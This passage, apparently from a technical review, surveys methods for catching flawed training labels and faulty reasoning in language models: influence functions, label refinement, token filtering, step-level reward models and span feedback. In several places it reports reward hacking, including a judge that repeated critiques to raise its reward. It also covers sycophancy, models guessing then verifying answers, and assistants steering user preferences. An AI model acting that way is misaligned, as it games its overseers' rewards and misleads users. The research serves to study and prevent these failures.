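Each gradient measures how an error changes with the model's weights. H, the Hessian, measures the curvature of the total training loss. The inverse of H converts a small push from one example into the resulting shift in the weights. A positive result means the example makes the model worse on the trusted set.

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) used influence functions to search for biased labels. They took 15,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers and flipped 6.6% of the labels to favour the longer answer. In a second experiment, they flipped 4.2% to favour the more sycophantic answer, the one that flattered or agreed with the user. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each set and ranked the labels by influence, using trusted comparisons in which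 the preferred answer was helpful and either short or free of flattery.

A randomly chosen length-biased label ranked above an unbiased one 80% of the time, and a sycophantic label ranked above an unbiased one 71% of the time. Other scoring methods reached about 60%, where 50% is chance. As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. When they came from a different dataset, the figure for length bias dropped to 62%.

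The team then applied the method to the original labels. People reviewed the 100 that it ranked most suspicious and judged 47 wrong, 38 right and 15 ties. They judged 13 wrong in a random sample of 100. A reviewer following the ranking finds 3.6 times as many errors per label read, not counting the time it takes to assemble the trusted set. The ranking still needs a reviewer, because flipping all 100 labels would have corrected 47 and made 38 correct ones wrong.

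In a second experiment, Min and colleagues used the same calculation to change how a labeller judges. They simulated an expert, Alice, who labels 432 pairs of answers, and a non-expert, Bob, who labels 8,218. Both score an answer as a weighted sum of its correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but with different weights. Alice's are 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33, so she marks down wordy answers. Influence functions sorted Bob's labels into those that helped and those that hurt a reward model's performance on Alice's pairs. A simple classifier then found the weights that best separated the two sets, and Bob adopted them.

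Bob's agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, but the accuracy of the reward model trained on his labels rose by only 2.2%. Two other ways of choosing the helpful and harmful labels made him worse. Alice and Bob were both simulated, on the assumption that they would give every answer the same score for correctness and differ only in how much weight they give it. Real non-experts often misjudge correctness, which changing the weights wouldn't fix.

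Examples that carry the same flag can also differ in influence. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. Afterward, 45% of its answers to a varied set of questions were misaligned. Deleting a random fifth of the data barely changed that rate. Deleting the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and deleting the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Deleting the fifth that a safety classifier rated most harmful didn't change the rate significantly. All of these examples deserve the flag "harmful", but the flag doesn't show which ones to remove first.

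Influence scores take a lot of compute for large models. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) combines them with last-layer retraining, so the Hessian covers only one layer and takes much less compute to invert.

### Replacing an answer instead of deleting it

Deleting a flagged example doesn't show the model a better answer. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared deleting examples with rewriting their answers in four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They wanted the models to decline more often when a question has no reliable answer, and used influence functions to pick 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples. Deleting those examples or doubling their weight had small, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing their answers with a refusal reliably made the models decline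 more, and replacing them with a direct answer made them decline less. Paulo and colleagues got clearer effects from deletion, perhaps because they removed a fifth of a dataset that contained only bad advice.

A replacement has to come from somewhere, and expert answers are expensive. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, let the model write the replacements and ask an unreliable judge only which version is better. Each round of their method, iterative label refinement, has five steps:

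1. Split the demonstrations (the example answers used for fine-tuning) into two halves.
2. Fine-tune one model on each half.
3. Have each model answer the questions in the half it hasn't seen, so that it can't repeat memorized mistakes.
4. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
5. Replace a demonstration when the judge prefers the new answer, up to 15% of the dataset per round, then fine-tune a fresh model on the result.

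The judge's preference works as a flag on the old demonstration. DPO uses the same kind of comparison to update the model itself.

Ye and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following, using small language models to supply faulty demonstrations and comparisons. Label refinement beat DPO in all four pairings of task and model size, and DPO added little or nothing to the initial fine-tuning. The reason seems to be DPO's β setting, which keeps the model close to its starting point. A low β let the model overfit mistakes in the comparisons, while a high β prevented this but also kept the model from unlearning errors in its demonstrations. Label refinement avoids this problem by starting afresh each round. When the demonstrations and comparisons were reliable, DPO worked well and refinement was unnecessary.

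The researchers repeated the experiment with people working under time pressure. Workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations, and 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. A round of 1,000 comparisons took roughly 8 to 17 hours, about half as long as writing the demonstrations. In one comparison, a worker chose the model's correct explanation of "random forest", a machine-learning method, over another worker's description of it as a forest missing from maps. Over two rounds, label refinement again improved the model more than DPO did for the same number of comparisons.

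The comparisons are necessary, since replacing demonstrations without asking a judge made the models worse. Ye and colleagues argue that the data improve as long as the judge is right more than half the time. That holds if the model's version is the better one in half of the disputed pairs. In general, if the model's version is better in a share p of them and the judge is right with probability a, the net gain per pair is

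p × a − (1 − p) × (1 − a) = p + a − 1

With p = 0.3, the judge has to be right more than 70% of the time.

In the simulated mathematics experiments, the method considered a new answer only if its final number differed from the old one. So it could never replace a demonstration that had the right number but a false reason, like the dose answer, with one that had the same number and a sound reason.

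### How much of an example should a flag cover?

Deleting a flagged document also removes its harmless parts. Rathi and Radford (2026) measured this effect in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch and tried to keep them from learning medicine while preserving related knowledge such as biology. One classifier flagged whole documents for deletion. Another flagged single tokens, which they either just left out of the training loss or also hid from the model behind a placeholder.

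For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering whole documents did. Token filtering could also remove much more medical ability. A model trained on unfiltered data needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the largest token-filtered model, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

The filtered models also differed in what they learned from later training. Rathi and Radford taught them to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with hidden tokens refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing other requests notably more often. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

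A classifier can learn to filter individual tokens from coarser labels. When the team trained the token classifier on labels for whole sentences or documents, it was only slightly worse at picking out medical tokens, and models trained on the data it filtered came close to those trained on data filtered with token labels. A classifier that sees many flagged and unflagged documents can learn which words distinguish them, much as the six flags on the dose answers single out the false reason. Language models supplied these labels, so the experiment doesn't measure how many human hours this would save, but it suggests that an overseer could flag documents and leave the finer sorting to a classifier.

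However, a false reason is often harder to recognize than medical vocabulary. "Adults take three doses" uses the same words as a sound sentence about dosing, so a classifier trained on document flags could learn to remove talk of adults and doses in general. Highlighting the evidence that should decide the answer would help prevent this. Some traits also pass from one model to another through data in which a reader would find nothing to flag.

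## Does labelling every reasoning step beat labelling the answer?

An annotator who labels steps can mark "adults take three doses" as wrong even when 100 mg is the right answer. An outcome label can't record that mistake, and a flag can't show which line it is on. But labelling steps requires the annotator to check every line. Researchers have tested whether this is worthwhile mostly in mathematics, where solutions divide into steps and a program can check the answers. Their results show that step labels now give little advantage in picking right answers, but a large one in finding false reasoning behind those answers.

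### How step labels become a score

A process-supervised reward model reads a solution and, at the end of each step, outputs the probability that the step is correct. Training minimizes

loss = −Σ ln(probability given to the annotator's label for that step)

Suppose the annotator reads the answer to the three-dose order, marks step 1 correct and step 2 incorrect, and stops there. Before training, the reward model gives step 1 a 0.98 chance of being correct and step 2 a 0.90 chance. That leaves a probability of only 0.10 for the annotator's label on step 2, so the loss is −ln 0.98 − ln 0.10 = 2.32. Almost all of this loss comes from step 2, so training mainly lowers that step's score. If the score falls to 0.20, the loss falls to −ln 0.98 − ln 0.80 = 0.24.

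To compare whole solutions, developers have to combine the step scores into one number. The table shows these combined scores for the faulty answer and for an answer that takes the number three from the doctor's order.

| Reason for dividing by three | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Adults take three doses" | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| "The order is for three doses" | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

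Step scores can be combined into a score for the whole solution by taking their product or their minimum. If each score is the chance that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the chance that every step is correct. The product slightly penalizes longer solutions. If every step scores 0.98, the product is 0.90 for five steps and 0.67 for twenty. The minimum avoids this penalty but ignores every step except the weakest. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study of competition mathematics, found little difference between the two. Its reward model picked a correct answer for 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

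Developers can use the combined score to choose the best of many sampled answers, or as the reward in reinforcement learning. Suppose the dose model samples eight answers to the three-dose order, two with the sound reason and six with the false one. Outcome labels score all eight the same, which gives GRPO no training signal. With the products from the table, the average score is 0.36. Each token gets a weight of about +0.54 in a sound answer and about −0.18 in a faulty one. The weights on the shared first line cancel, and training shifts the model towards reading the order.

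### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues compared two ways of training a 70-billion-parameter model to write solutions to grade-school word problems. In one, the model imitated solutions written by people. In the other, it started from a prompt with five worked examples and then learned from whichever of its own solutions reached the right answer. In both cases, an outcome-supervised reward model helped choose among 96 attempts at each test problem. The final-answer error was 14.8% with imitation and 16.6% with learning from final answers, but the second method needed only a few tokens of human labelling per problem instead of hundreds.

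The methods differed more in trace error, the share of correct answers that contain a wrong step. It was 12.4% for the version that learned from final answers and 3.8% for what Uesato and colleagues call their best process-based method, which used step labels both in reinforcement learning and in choosing answers. In one of their examples, a model correctly answers that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but after calculating that he uses six a day, it doubles this because "there are 2 days in a day".

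The other versions make the comparison less clear-cut than these two figures suggest. The ranges in the table run from the errors both raters marked to the errors at least one of them marked.

| Starting point | Further training on | Reward model that chose answers | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-example prompt | Final answers | Outcome-supervised | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8%) |
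| Five-example prompt | Outcome-supervised reward model | Outcome-supervised | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4%) |
| Human solutions | Nothing | Outcome-supervised | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3%) |
| Human solutions | Final answers | Outcome-supervised | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9%) |
| Human solutions | Nothing | Process-supervised | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5%) |
| Human solutions | Process-supervised reward model | Process-supervised | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1%) |

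The raters disagreed so often that the range of trace error for the worst version overlaps the range for every other version. Every version that started from human solutions had a trace error of about 4%, including one that then trained on final answers alone. Uesato and colleagues count human solutions as process-based feedback because the solutions demonstrate every step. But the step labels lowered trace error only from 4.4% to 3.5%, a difference well within the disagreement between raters. Most of the improvement seems to come from imitating the human solutions.

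Step labels may have added little because the outcome-supervised reward model had already learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed with the annotators' step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a valid step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally and comparing. This would also explain why training on that reward model's scores, rather than directly on final answers, cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. It may therefore not extend to the dose shortcut, which often leads to a right answer.

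The process-supervised reward model also had little data, with about 9,900 step labels on 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues collected far more in PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, which a version of GPT-4 wrote for 12,000 problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. Steps after an error are hard to judge, since they can follow correctly from a false premise. Stopping there also simplified the comparison with outcome labels. For a fully correct solution, both kinds of label give the same information, and for a faulty one, the step labels add only the location of the first error.

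For each of 500 test problems, the process-supervised reward model chose among 1,860 solutions, and 78.2% of its choices had the right answer. It beat an outcome-supervised reward model and majority voting, which picks the most common answer. It also led on more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, scoring 72.9% against 63.8% for the outcome-supervised model and 61.3% for majority voting. However, the outcome-supervised model had learned from about ten times as many solutions, while the process-supervised model had learned from solutions that the team picked because they were hard to judge.

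Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, using their large reward model in place of human labellers. They gave the same solutions three kinds of label:

- step labels from the large reward model, up to the first error;
- a single verdict from the large reward model, "correct" only if it accepted every step;
- a check of the final answer.

Step labels gave the best results for every amount of data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The single verdict from the large reward model came second, ahead of the final-answer check, because it rejected solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. Step labels therefore beat answer checking partly because they judge the whole solution more strictly, which doesn't depend on granularity, and partly because labelling each step shows where the error is.

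The trend also helps to reconcile the two studies. A small amount of step labelling did about as well as a large amount of outcome labelling, which fits what Uesato and colleagues found. With more step labels, the process-supervised reward model did better than the outcome-supervised one.

Both studies' scores are now out of date. By early 2025, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba had reached 87.1% on the same benchmark by majority vote among eight answers. Lightman and colleagues showed that step labels produce a better judge of final answers than answer labels do. But they never trained the model that wrote the solutions, so they left open whether training with such a judge would improve a model's reasoning.

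### Choosing which solutions to label

Marking an error that the reward model already catches gives it no new information. Lightman and colleagues therefore showed their labellers mostly "convincing" wrong answers, which were solutions that the current reward model scored highly but that ended in a wrong result. The reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each.

The team measured the benefit of labelling convincing wrong answers in the small-scale setting. They trained a small reward model on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 solutions per problem. They then built a training set from the solutions it found most convincing, with 80% drawn from those with wrong answers and 20% from the rest. Matching the resulting performance with randomly picked solutions would have taken about 2.6 times as many labels. Retraining the small model as new labels came in should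 have helped further, but the process became unstable and brought no gain.

The figure of 2.6 is based on the number of labels, not the time spent labelling. The large reward model supplied the labels in this experiment, and it takes no longer to label a subtle error than an obvious one. A person probably takes longer over subtle errors, so the gain in corrective leverage is likely to be smaller for human overseers.

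Selecting solutions with wrong answers also means that annotators see fewer cases of false reasoning behind right answers. Only 14.2% of the solutions in PRM800K end in a correct answer. Under this selection method, an annotator would rarely see the dose model's answer to a three-dose order, where a step label can mark an error that an answer check misses. An overseer who wants to lower trace error would need a different selection method, for instance picking right answers in which at least one step has a low score.

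### Picking answers and finding errors

Those cases are common on hard problems. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 solutions from twelve open models and had experts with doctoral-level training find the first error in each. Among solutions with the right final answer, the share with a wrong step was

- 3.5% on grade-school problems;
- 18.8% on the competition problems that Lightman and colleagues used;
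- 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of Olympiad-level problems.

The team discarded about 30% of solutions, mainly because the experts couldn't agree, so the true rates on hard problems are uncertain. But the rates rise so steeply with difficulty that the discarded cases are unlikely to explain the trend. This rise also means that the grade-school problems Uesato and colleagues studied are close to the most favourable case for outcome labels.

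Reward models that do well at picking answers can be poor at finding these errors. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which Alibaba's Qwen team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on step labels from three sources. One set came from the experiment described earlier, in which a model finishes the solution several times from each step and the success rate decides the label. Another came from a language model that judged each step directly, and the third was the human labels in PRM800K. The team then measured how often each reward model picked a right answer from eight candidates, and how well it located the first error in solutions from ProcessBench.

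| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Right answer picked from eight | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the solution repeatedly | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The three kinds of labels rank in opposite order on picking answers and finding errors. Human labels, with less than a third of the data, gave the worst results at picking answers and the best at finding errors. The differences are large for finding errors but small for picking answers, where none of the three beat a majority vote, at 66.2%.

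Zhang and colleagues explain the reversal by arguing that the first measure can penalize good judges of steps. Such a judge gives a low score to a solution that reaches the right answer through false reasoning, and may then pick a different solution with a wrong answer. A judge that accepts the false reasoning avoids this error. Developers who tune reward models on this measure therefore push them towards judging answers. Four public models meant to score steps gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the final answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

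The team also tested reward models on the 521 ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. The model trained on human labels located the error in 38.2% of them, averaged over the four problem sets. The same model trained on earlier automatic labels from the Math-Shepherd project located it in 3.8%. This is the most direct evidence in this section that human step labels can help catch errors that a correct final answer hides, although the model trained on them still missed more than half of these errors.

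Two larger Qwen reward models, each with 72 billion parameters, show the same split. The process-supervised model picked a right answer 69.3% of the time and the outcome-supervised model 68.9%, but on ProcessBench they scored 78.3 and 38.9, respectively.

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a wider range of flaws than first errors. GPT-4o rewrote correct solutions from PRM800K to introduce particular faults, such as contradictions, circular arguments and missing premises. The best of 25 models scored 68.8, compared with 83.8 for people. Volunteers checked a tenth of the rewritten solutions and judged more than 92% of the changes sound, but the artificial faults may still be easier or harder to notice than natural ones.

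Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, lists some tests in other fields, including one that covers logic, physics, chemistry, medicine, biology and code. But a test in medicine doesn't require step labels for training in medicine, which are much rarer than tests.

### Replacing the annotator

Paying people to label each step is expensive, so most later work has tried to label steps automatically. One method needs only computing power and a reference answer: it finishes the solution several times from each step and checks how often the result matches the reference. Zhang and colleagues got the best results from this method by counting a step as correct if any of eight attempts from that point reached the reference answer. By that rule, the false reason in the dose answer counts as correct.

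The resulting scores also need to be combined differently. Each one estimates the chance of eventual success, so multiplying them counts the same uncertainty several times. If the success rate is 0.8 after each of three sound steps, the product is 0.51, although the solution still has a 0.8 chance of succeeding. Zhang and colleagues found that using the score after the last step works better for labels of this kind, while the product or minimum works better for labels from people or a language model.

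For their own reward models, they kept a solution only if two automatic sources, the repeated attempts and a language-model judge, agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data. A reward model trained on this remainder found errors about as well as one trained on everything the judge had labelled. If the judge spots the false reason in the dose answer, the two sources disagree and the solution is dropped, so the reward model isn't taught whether that step is correct or wrong.

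*SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2026) gives the judge more information by including a reference solution. The judge, a language model, matches each step of the solution it is checking to the relevant reference steps or parts of the question, explains its verdict and then labels the step, all in one pass. For the dose answer, the reference would say that the order is for three doses, so the judge could notice that the model gave a different reason, which comparing only the final answers would not reveal.

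The reference-guided judge used 2.3 times fewer tokens than repeated attempts. On 56 hand-labelled competition problems, the two methods were about equally accurate, with 76.2% and 76.4% of step labels correct. The steps that the reference-guided judge marked as wrong usually were wrong, but it missed many others. Repeated attempts caught most wrong steps but also marked many correct steps as wrong. Rizvi and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

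The reward models trained on these labels also let wrong steps pass. On the competition part of ProcessBench, the better of the two located only 16.0% of errors, compared with 48.0% for the Qwen model trained on PRM800K. They were almost equal at recognizing sound solutions, at 89.2% and 90.1%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the first model had 3 billion parameters rather than 7 billion and trained on about a sixth as many solutions. It was still slightly better than an outcome-supervised reward model at its main job of choosing answers, by 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points on competition problems. But it missed too many errors to replace an annotator for an overseer who cares about false reasons.

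### Step labels in 2026

Reinforcement learning is hard to do without automatic grading because it involves so many solutions. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero on about 5.3 million solutions (10,400 rounds of 512), while PRM800K, a dataset of human step labels, covers 75,000. Human step labels can be used at that scale only by training a reward model to imitate them.

DeepSeek decided against using neural reward models for reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that they are prone to *reward hacking*, in which the model being trained finds outputs that score well without being good. Retraining the reward model to keep up takes computing power and complicates the process. R1-Zero was rewarded only for correct answers and the required format, and its accuracy on AIME, a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*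 (2026), which reconstructs the history of several research projects, adds two reasons DeepSeek gave for abandoning step rewards early on. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

The first two objections also apply to outcome-supervised reward models, which DeepSeek avoided as well. Only the other two are about granularity, and they are weaker in mathematics, where annotators do manage to label steps, than in an essay or a business plan, where a sentence may become a mistake only in light of what follows. DeepSeek's success shows that high accuracy doesn't require step rewards, but not that the reasoning was sound, since the reward never depended on it.

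Reward hacking does happen with rewards for intermediate work. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a judge to write critiques and rewarded it when they resembled human ones. Late in training, the judge wrote the same critique over and over, and its reward for critiques rose while its reward for correct verdicts fell. The paper's fix was to have the scoring model check for repetition first, but the judge could still find other ways to exploit the reward.

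Detailed supervision still helps with locating errors. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a comparison on ProcessBench in which a Qwen reward model with large-scale step supervision did best and a model trained on guessed step labels did very badly. But the Qwen model's step labels were generated automatically, and judges that reason in writing before giving a verdict have done better still. OpenAI's o1-mini, which was only prompted for the task, and the TIPS judge, which was trained on outcome labels, both beat the 72-billion-parameter Qwen reward model.

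Human step labels are therefore no longer the main material for training reward models in mathematics. They are now more valuable for testing automatic judges, because without them nobody could tell that a reward model picks good answers while missing most of the faulty reasoning. The failure they target persists. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of difficult science benchmarks, describes models that guess an answer and verify it when the question calls for a derivation. It conjectures, but does not test, that rewarding final answers encourages this, and recommends penalizing flawed processes as well.

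### Errors that step labels don't reach

Omissions are hard to label because a label needs a step to attach to. Suppose the doctor's order also limits the daily amount to 250 mg, and the model overlooks this. It calculates 300 mg a day, reads from the order that there are three doses, and divides to get 100 mg. Each line is fine by itself, but the right dose is about 83 mg. The annotator can mark the division as wrong because it uses the wrong daily amount, but that label is attached to a true equation, "300 ÷ 3 = 100", and doesn't mention the limit.

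Reward models have the same difficulty. On missing premises, the public step-scoring models that Song and colleagues tested averaged 54.4, compared with 81.6 for people. Lightman and colleagues give an example from their own reward model. In the problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same colours as before. The solution counts five ways to return the same colour, one for each colour, but overlooks that Bob now has two balls of that colour to choose from. The reward model accepted this step, which led to an answer of 1/6 instead of 1/3.

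A solution can also consist of correct steps that make no progress, which Lightman and colleagues labelled "neutral". In an early phase of the project, labellers extended solutions one step at a time and often got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that never approached an answer. The final reward model counted neutral steps as positive. This worked slightly better for choosing among finished solutions, scoring 78.2%, against 77.4% when neutral counted as negative. A reward model that guides a solution as it is being written would need to distinguish neutral steps from useful ones. Public models also do poorly at detecting redundant steps, averaging 50.5 on that category in PRMBench, compared with 80.2 for people.

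A step's advantage is its effect on the chance of eventual success, so it measures progress. A valid but pointless step has an advantage of about zero, and a step that commits the model to a hopeless plan has a negative one. Advantages miss false reasons that don't change the answer, so a developer who wants both sound reasoning and good plans has to combine a judgment of validity with an estimate of progress.

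Uesato and colleagues argue for judging actions one at a time because this ignores where the actions lead. With outcome labels, an assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction could learn to steer them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. Having a person judge each action on its merits removes this incentive, because a later change in the users' preferences doesn't raise the reward for the action that caused it. But the person may still miss a series of harmless-looking actions that adds up to manipulation, and labels on individual actions provide no place to record it.

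Step labels apply to the reasoning a model writes out. Uesato and colleagues caution that this written reasoning need not represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which takes place in the network's activations. Training on step labels can therefore reward the model for writing a sound reason that it doesn't use. Penalizing written thoughts can also change what the model writes without changing what it does.

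## What does a model learn from marked passages in its answers?

A span annotation can mark the false reason in the dose answer without marking the correct instruction to divide by three. It also works on answers that have no steps, such as summaries. In most experiments so far, models trained on marked passages did better than models trained on overall comparisons, and marking took annotators little extra time. The human marks' contribution to the gain is less certain, because in some of these experiments a language model also rewrote the marked passages.

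### A separate reward for each passage

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained one reward model for each type of error and used it to score every passage of an answer. The reward for token t is

r(t) = Σₖ wₖ × Rₖ(passage ending at t) − β log[π(t)/π₀(t)]

Here Rₖ is the score for error type k and wₖ is the weight the developers give that type. The model receives the score only at the last token of a passage. The final term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀.

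Suppose a reward model for false statements gives +1 to a sound sentence and −1 to a faulty one, and each score is multiplied by a weight of 0.5. The three steps of the dose answer then earn +0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Wu and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that credits each token only with rewards given at or after it. The division in step 3 is therefore not penalized for the false reason in step 2. Tokens before the penalty share some of it, but less the further away they are.

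One of their experiments isolates the effect of location. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue web text without becoming toxic, and an existing classifier supplied the scores. One version received a single reward at the end, based on the toxicity of the whole text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity before it minus the toxicity after it. For three sentences these rewards add up to

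(T₀ − T₁) + (T₁ − T₂) + (T₂ − T₃) = T₀ − T₃

so, apart from a constant, both versions had the same total reward. The worst of four sampled continuations had an average toxicity of 0.081 with sentence rewards and 0.130 with the single reward, compared with 0.192 before training. The team tuned the two versions separately, but the gain most likely comes from placing the reward close to its cause.

For the main experiment, annotators marked errors in about 2,800 answers that a small model had written from Wikipedia passages. They couldn't mark missing information at a specific point in the text, so they recorded it for the whole answer.

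| Type of error | Unit that receives a score | Agreement between two annotators | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83% | 69.6% |
| Incorrect or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 92% | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 70.9% |

A reward model trained on overall preferences picked the better of two answers 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wu and colleagues suggest that overall quality is more ambiguous to judge than one kind of fault.

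The model trained on passage rewards made fewer errors of fact and relevance than the one trained on preferences. Annotators found its answers more complete for 19.5% of test questions and less complete for 9.5%. The difference in overall quality was smaller. Annotators preferred its answers for 30.5% of the 200 questions and the other model's for 24.5%, with ties on the rest. Chance could easily produce that split of 61 to 49. Annotators took about the same time to mark one answer as to compare four, roughly six minutes.

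Developers also have to balance the separate rewards, since marking a fault doesn't determine how much that type of fault should matter. When the team removed the relevance reward, answers grew by about three-quarters because the model copied long stretches of the source passages. When they removed the reward for facts, the model gave short answers and made things up. Marks can also come from written critiques, as in the Text2Grad method.

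### A pair that differs in one passage

Developers can do without a reward model if someone rewrites the marked passage. The original and the rewritten answer then form a preference pair. For the dose answer, the pair would be:

| Step | Rejected answer (B) | Preferred answer (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The daily amount is 5 × 60 = 300 mg. | The daily amount is 5 × 60 = 300 mg. |
| 2 | Divide by three, because **adults take three doses**. | Divide by three, because **the order is for three doses**. |
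| 3 | 300 ÷ 3 = 100 mg per dose. | 300 ÷ 3 = 100 mg per dose. |

DPO works on the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers. Everything up to "because" is identical and cancels, which leaves

log π(A) − log π(B) = [log π(sound reason) − log π(false reason)] + [log π(step 3 after the sound reason) − log π(step 3 after the false reason)]

Most of the training signal therefore falls on the reason, and not on irrelevant differences such as length.

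D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, measured how much such differences matter. GPT-4-turbo lightly revised 32,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and the team trained the Llama model to prefer the revisions. Its score on a benchmark of hard questions rose by 2.9 points on average across the training run, and by 7.65 at its best. When GPT-4-turbo instead wrote the preferred answers from scratch, the same training method lowered the score by 2.7 points on average. GPT-4-turbo supplied the better answer in both cases, so the benefit seems to come from keeping the pairs similar, though the experiment involved no human marking.

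People can do the rewriting too. In *RLHF-V* (2023), annotators corrected the false passages in a model's answers about images, averaging 2.65 corrections per answer.

Very similar pairs can cause trouble for DPO, which looks only at the gap between the two answers. Training can lower the probability of both, as long as the rejected one falls further. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues therefore proposed losses that also fix the direction of change. Write r(A) = β log[π(A)/π₀(A)], and likewise for B. Their *APO-zero* loss is

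σ(r(B)) − σ(r(A))

which pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down. *APO-down* is

σ(r(A)) − σ(r(A) − r(B))

which pushes both down, the rejected answer further. It suits cases where even the preferred answer is worse than what the model usually writes.

### Marked passages against ordinary comparisons

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* compares the two kinds of feedback directly. Four annotators read pairs of long answers to questions about reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. They marked passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons for their marks, and chose the better answer. The data cover 277 answers, with 1,303 disliked passages and 145 liked ones.

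Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had written the answers, and it then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right, with the annotator's reasons in its prompt. Each version and the next formed a pair, giving 1,303 "stepwise" pairs. The researchers trained copies of the model on different sets of pairs, and people compared the copies' answers on 40 new prompts. The table gives each copy's Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses as in chess.

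| Training data | Elo | 95% interval for the difference from all stepwise edits |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise edits, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | – |
| Stepwise edits, 277 pairs | 1620 | −120 to +105 |
| Original against full rewrite | 1612 | −155 to +52 |
| Original against first edit only | 1525 | −183 to +52 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 1465 | −247 to −4 |
| None (starting model) | 1383 | −305 to −71 |
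| Imitation of the full rewrites | 1377 | −310 to −70 |

The 169-point gap between stepwise edits and ordinary comparisons means that people would prefer the stepwise-edit model's answer about 73% of the time. This gap is only just statistically significant, since its interval ends at −4. The 22-point gap between stepwise edits and full rewrites means a preference of about 53% and is not significant. The gap between stepwise edits and first edits is not significant with human judges, but it is clearly significant with an automatic judge that made many more comparisons. First edits may do worse because they mostly correct the openings of answers.

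The full protocol took 455 seconds per pair of answers, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for choosing the better one. The gain over the starting model was 251 Elo points instead of 82. The researchers calculate that their protocol is more than nine times as fast per training pair, but the number of pairs is a poor measure of value, since 277 stepwise pairs did about as well as 1,303. The small overhead depends on the task, because annotators had to read two long answers closely in either case and had done most of the work before they marked anything.

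The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The models trained on edits had first learned to imitate the full rewrites, while the model trained on ordinary comparisons had not. This probably mattered little, because imitation alone barely changed the rating. The researchers also chose the best loss for each kind of data, APO-down for the edits and DPO for ordinary comparisons. DPO sometimes made training on stepwise pairs collapse, so a developer who swapped in stepwise pairs without changing the loss might see no benefit.

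### How much do the marks contribute?

The 1634 rating reflects the combined effect of a human mark, a human reason and a model's rewrite. The researchers did not test the same rewriter with passages it had picked itself, so their result can't show how much the human marks added. Other experiments vary these parts separately.

Marks can help without any rewriting. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, trained translation models directly on passages that professional translators had marked as errors. For a marked passage with severity w, the loss is

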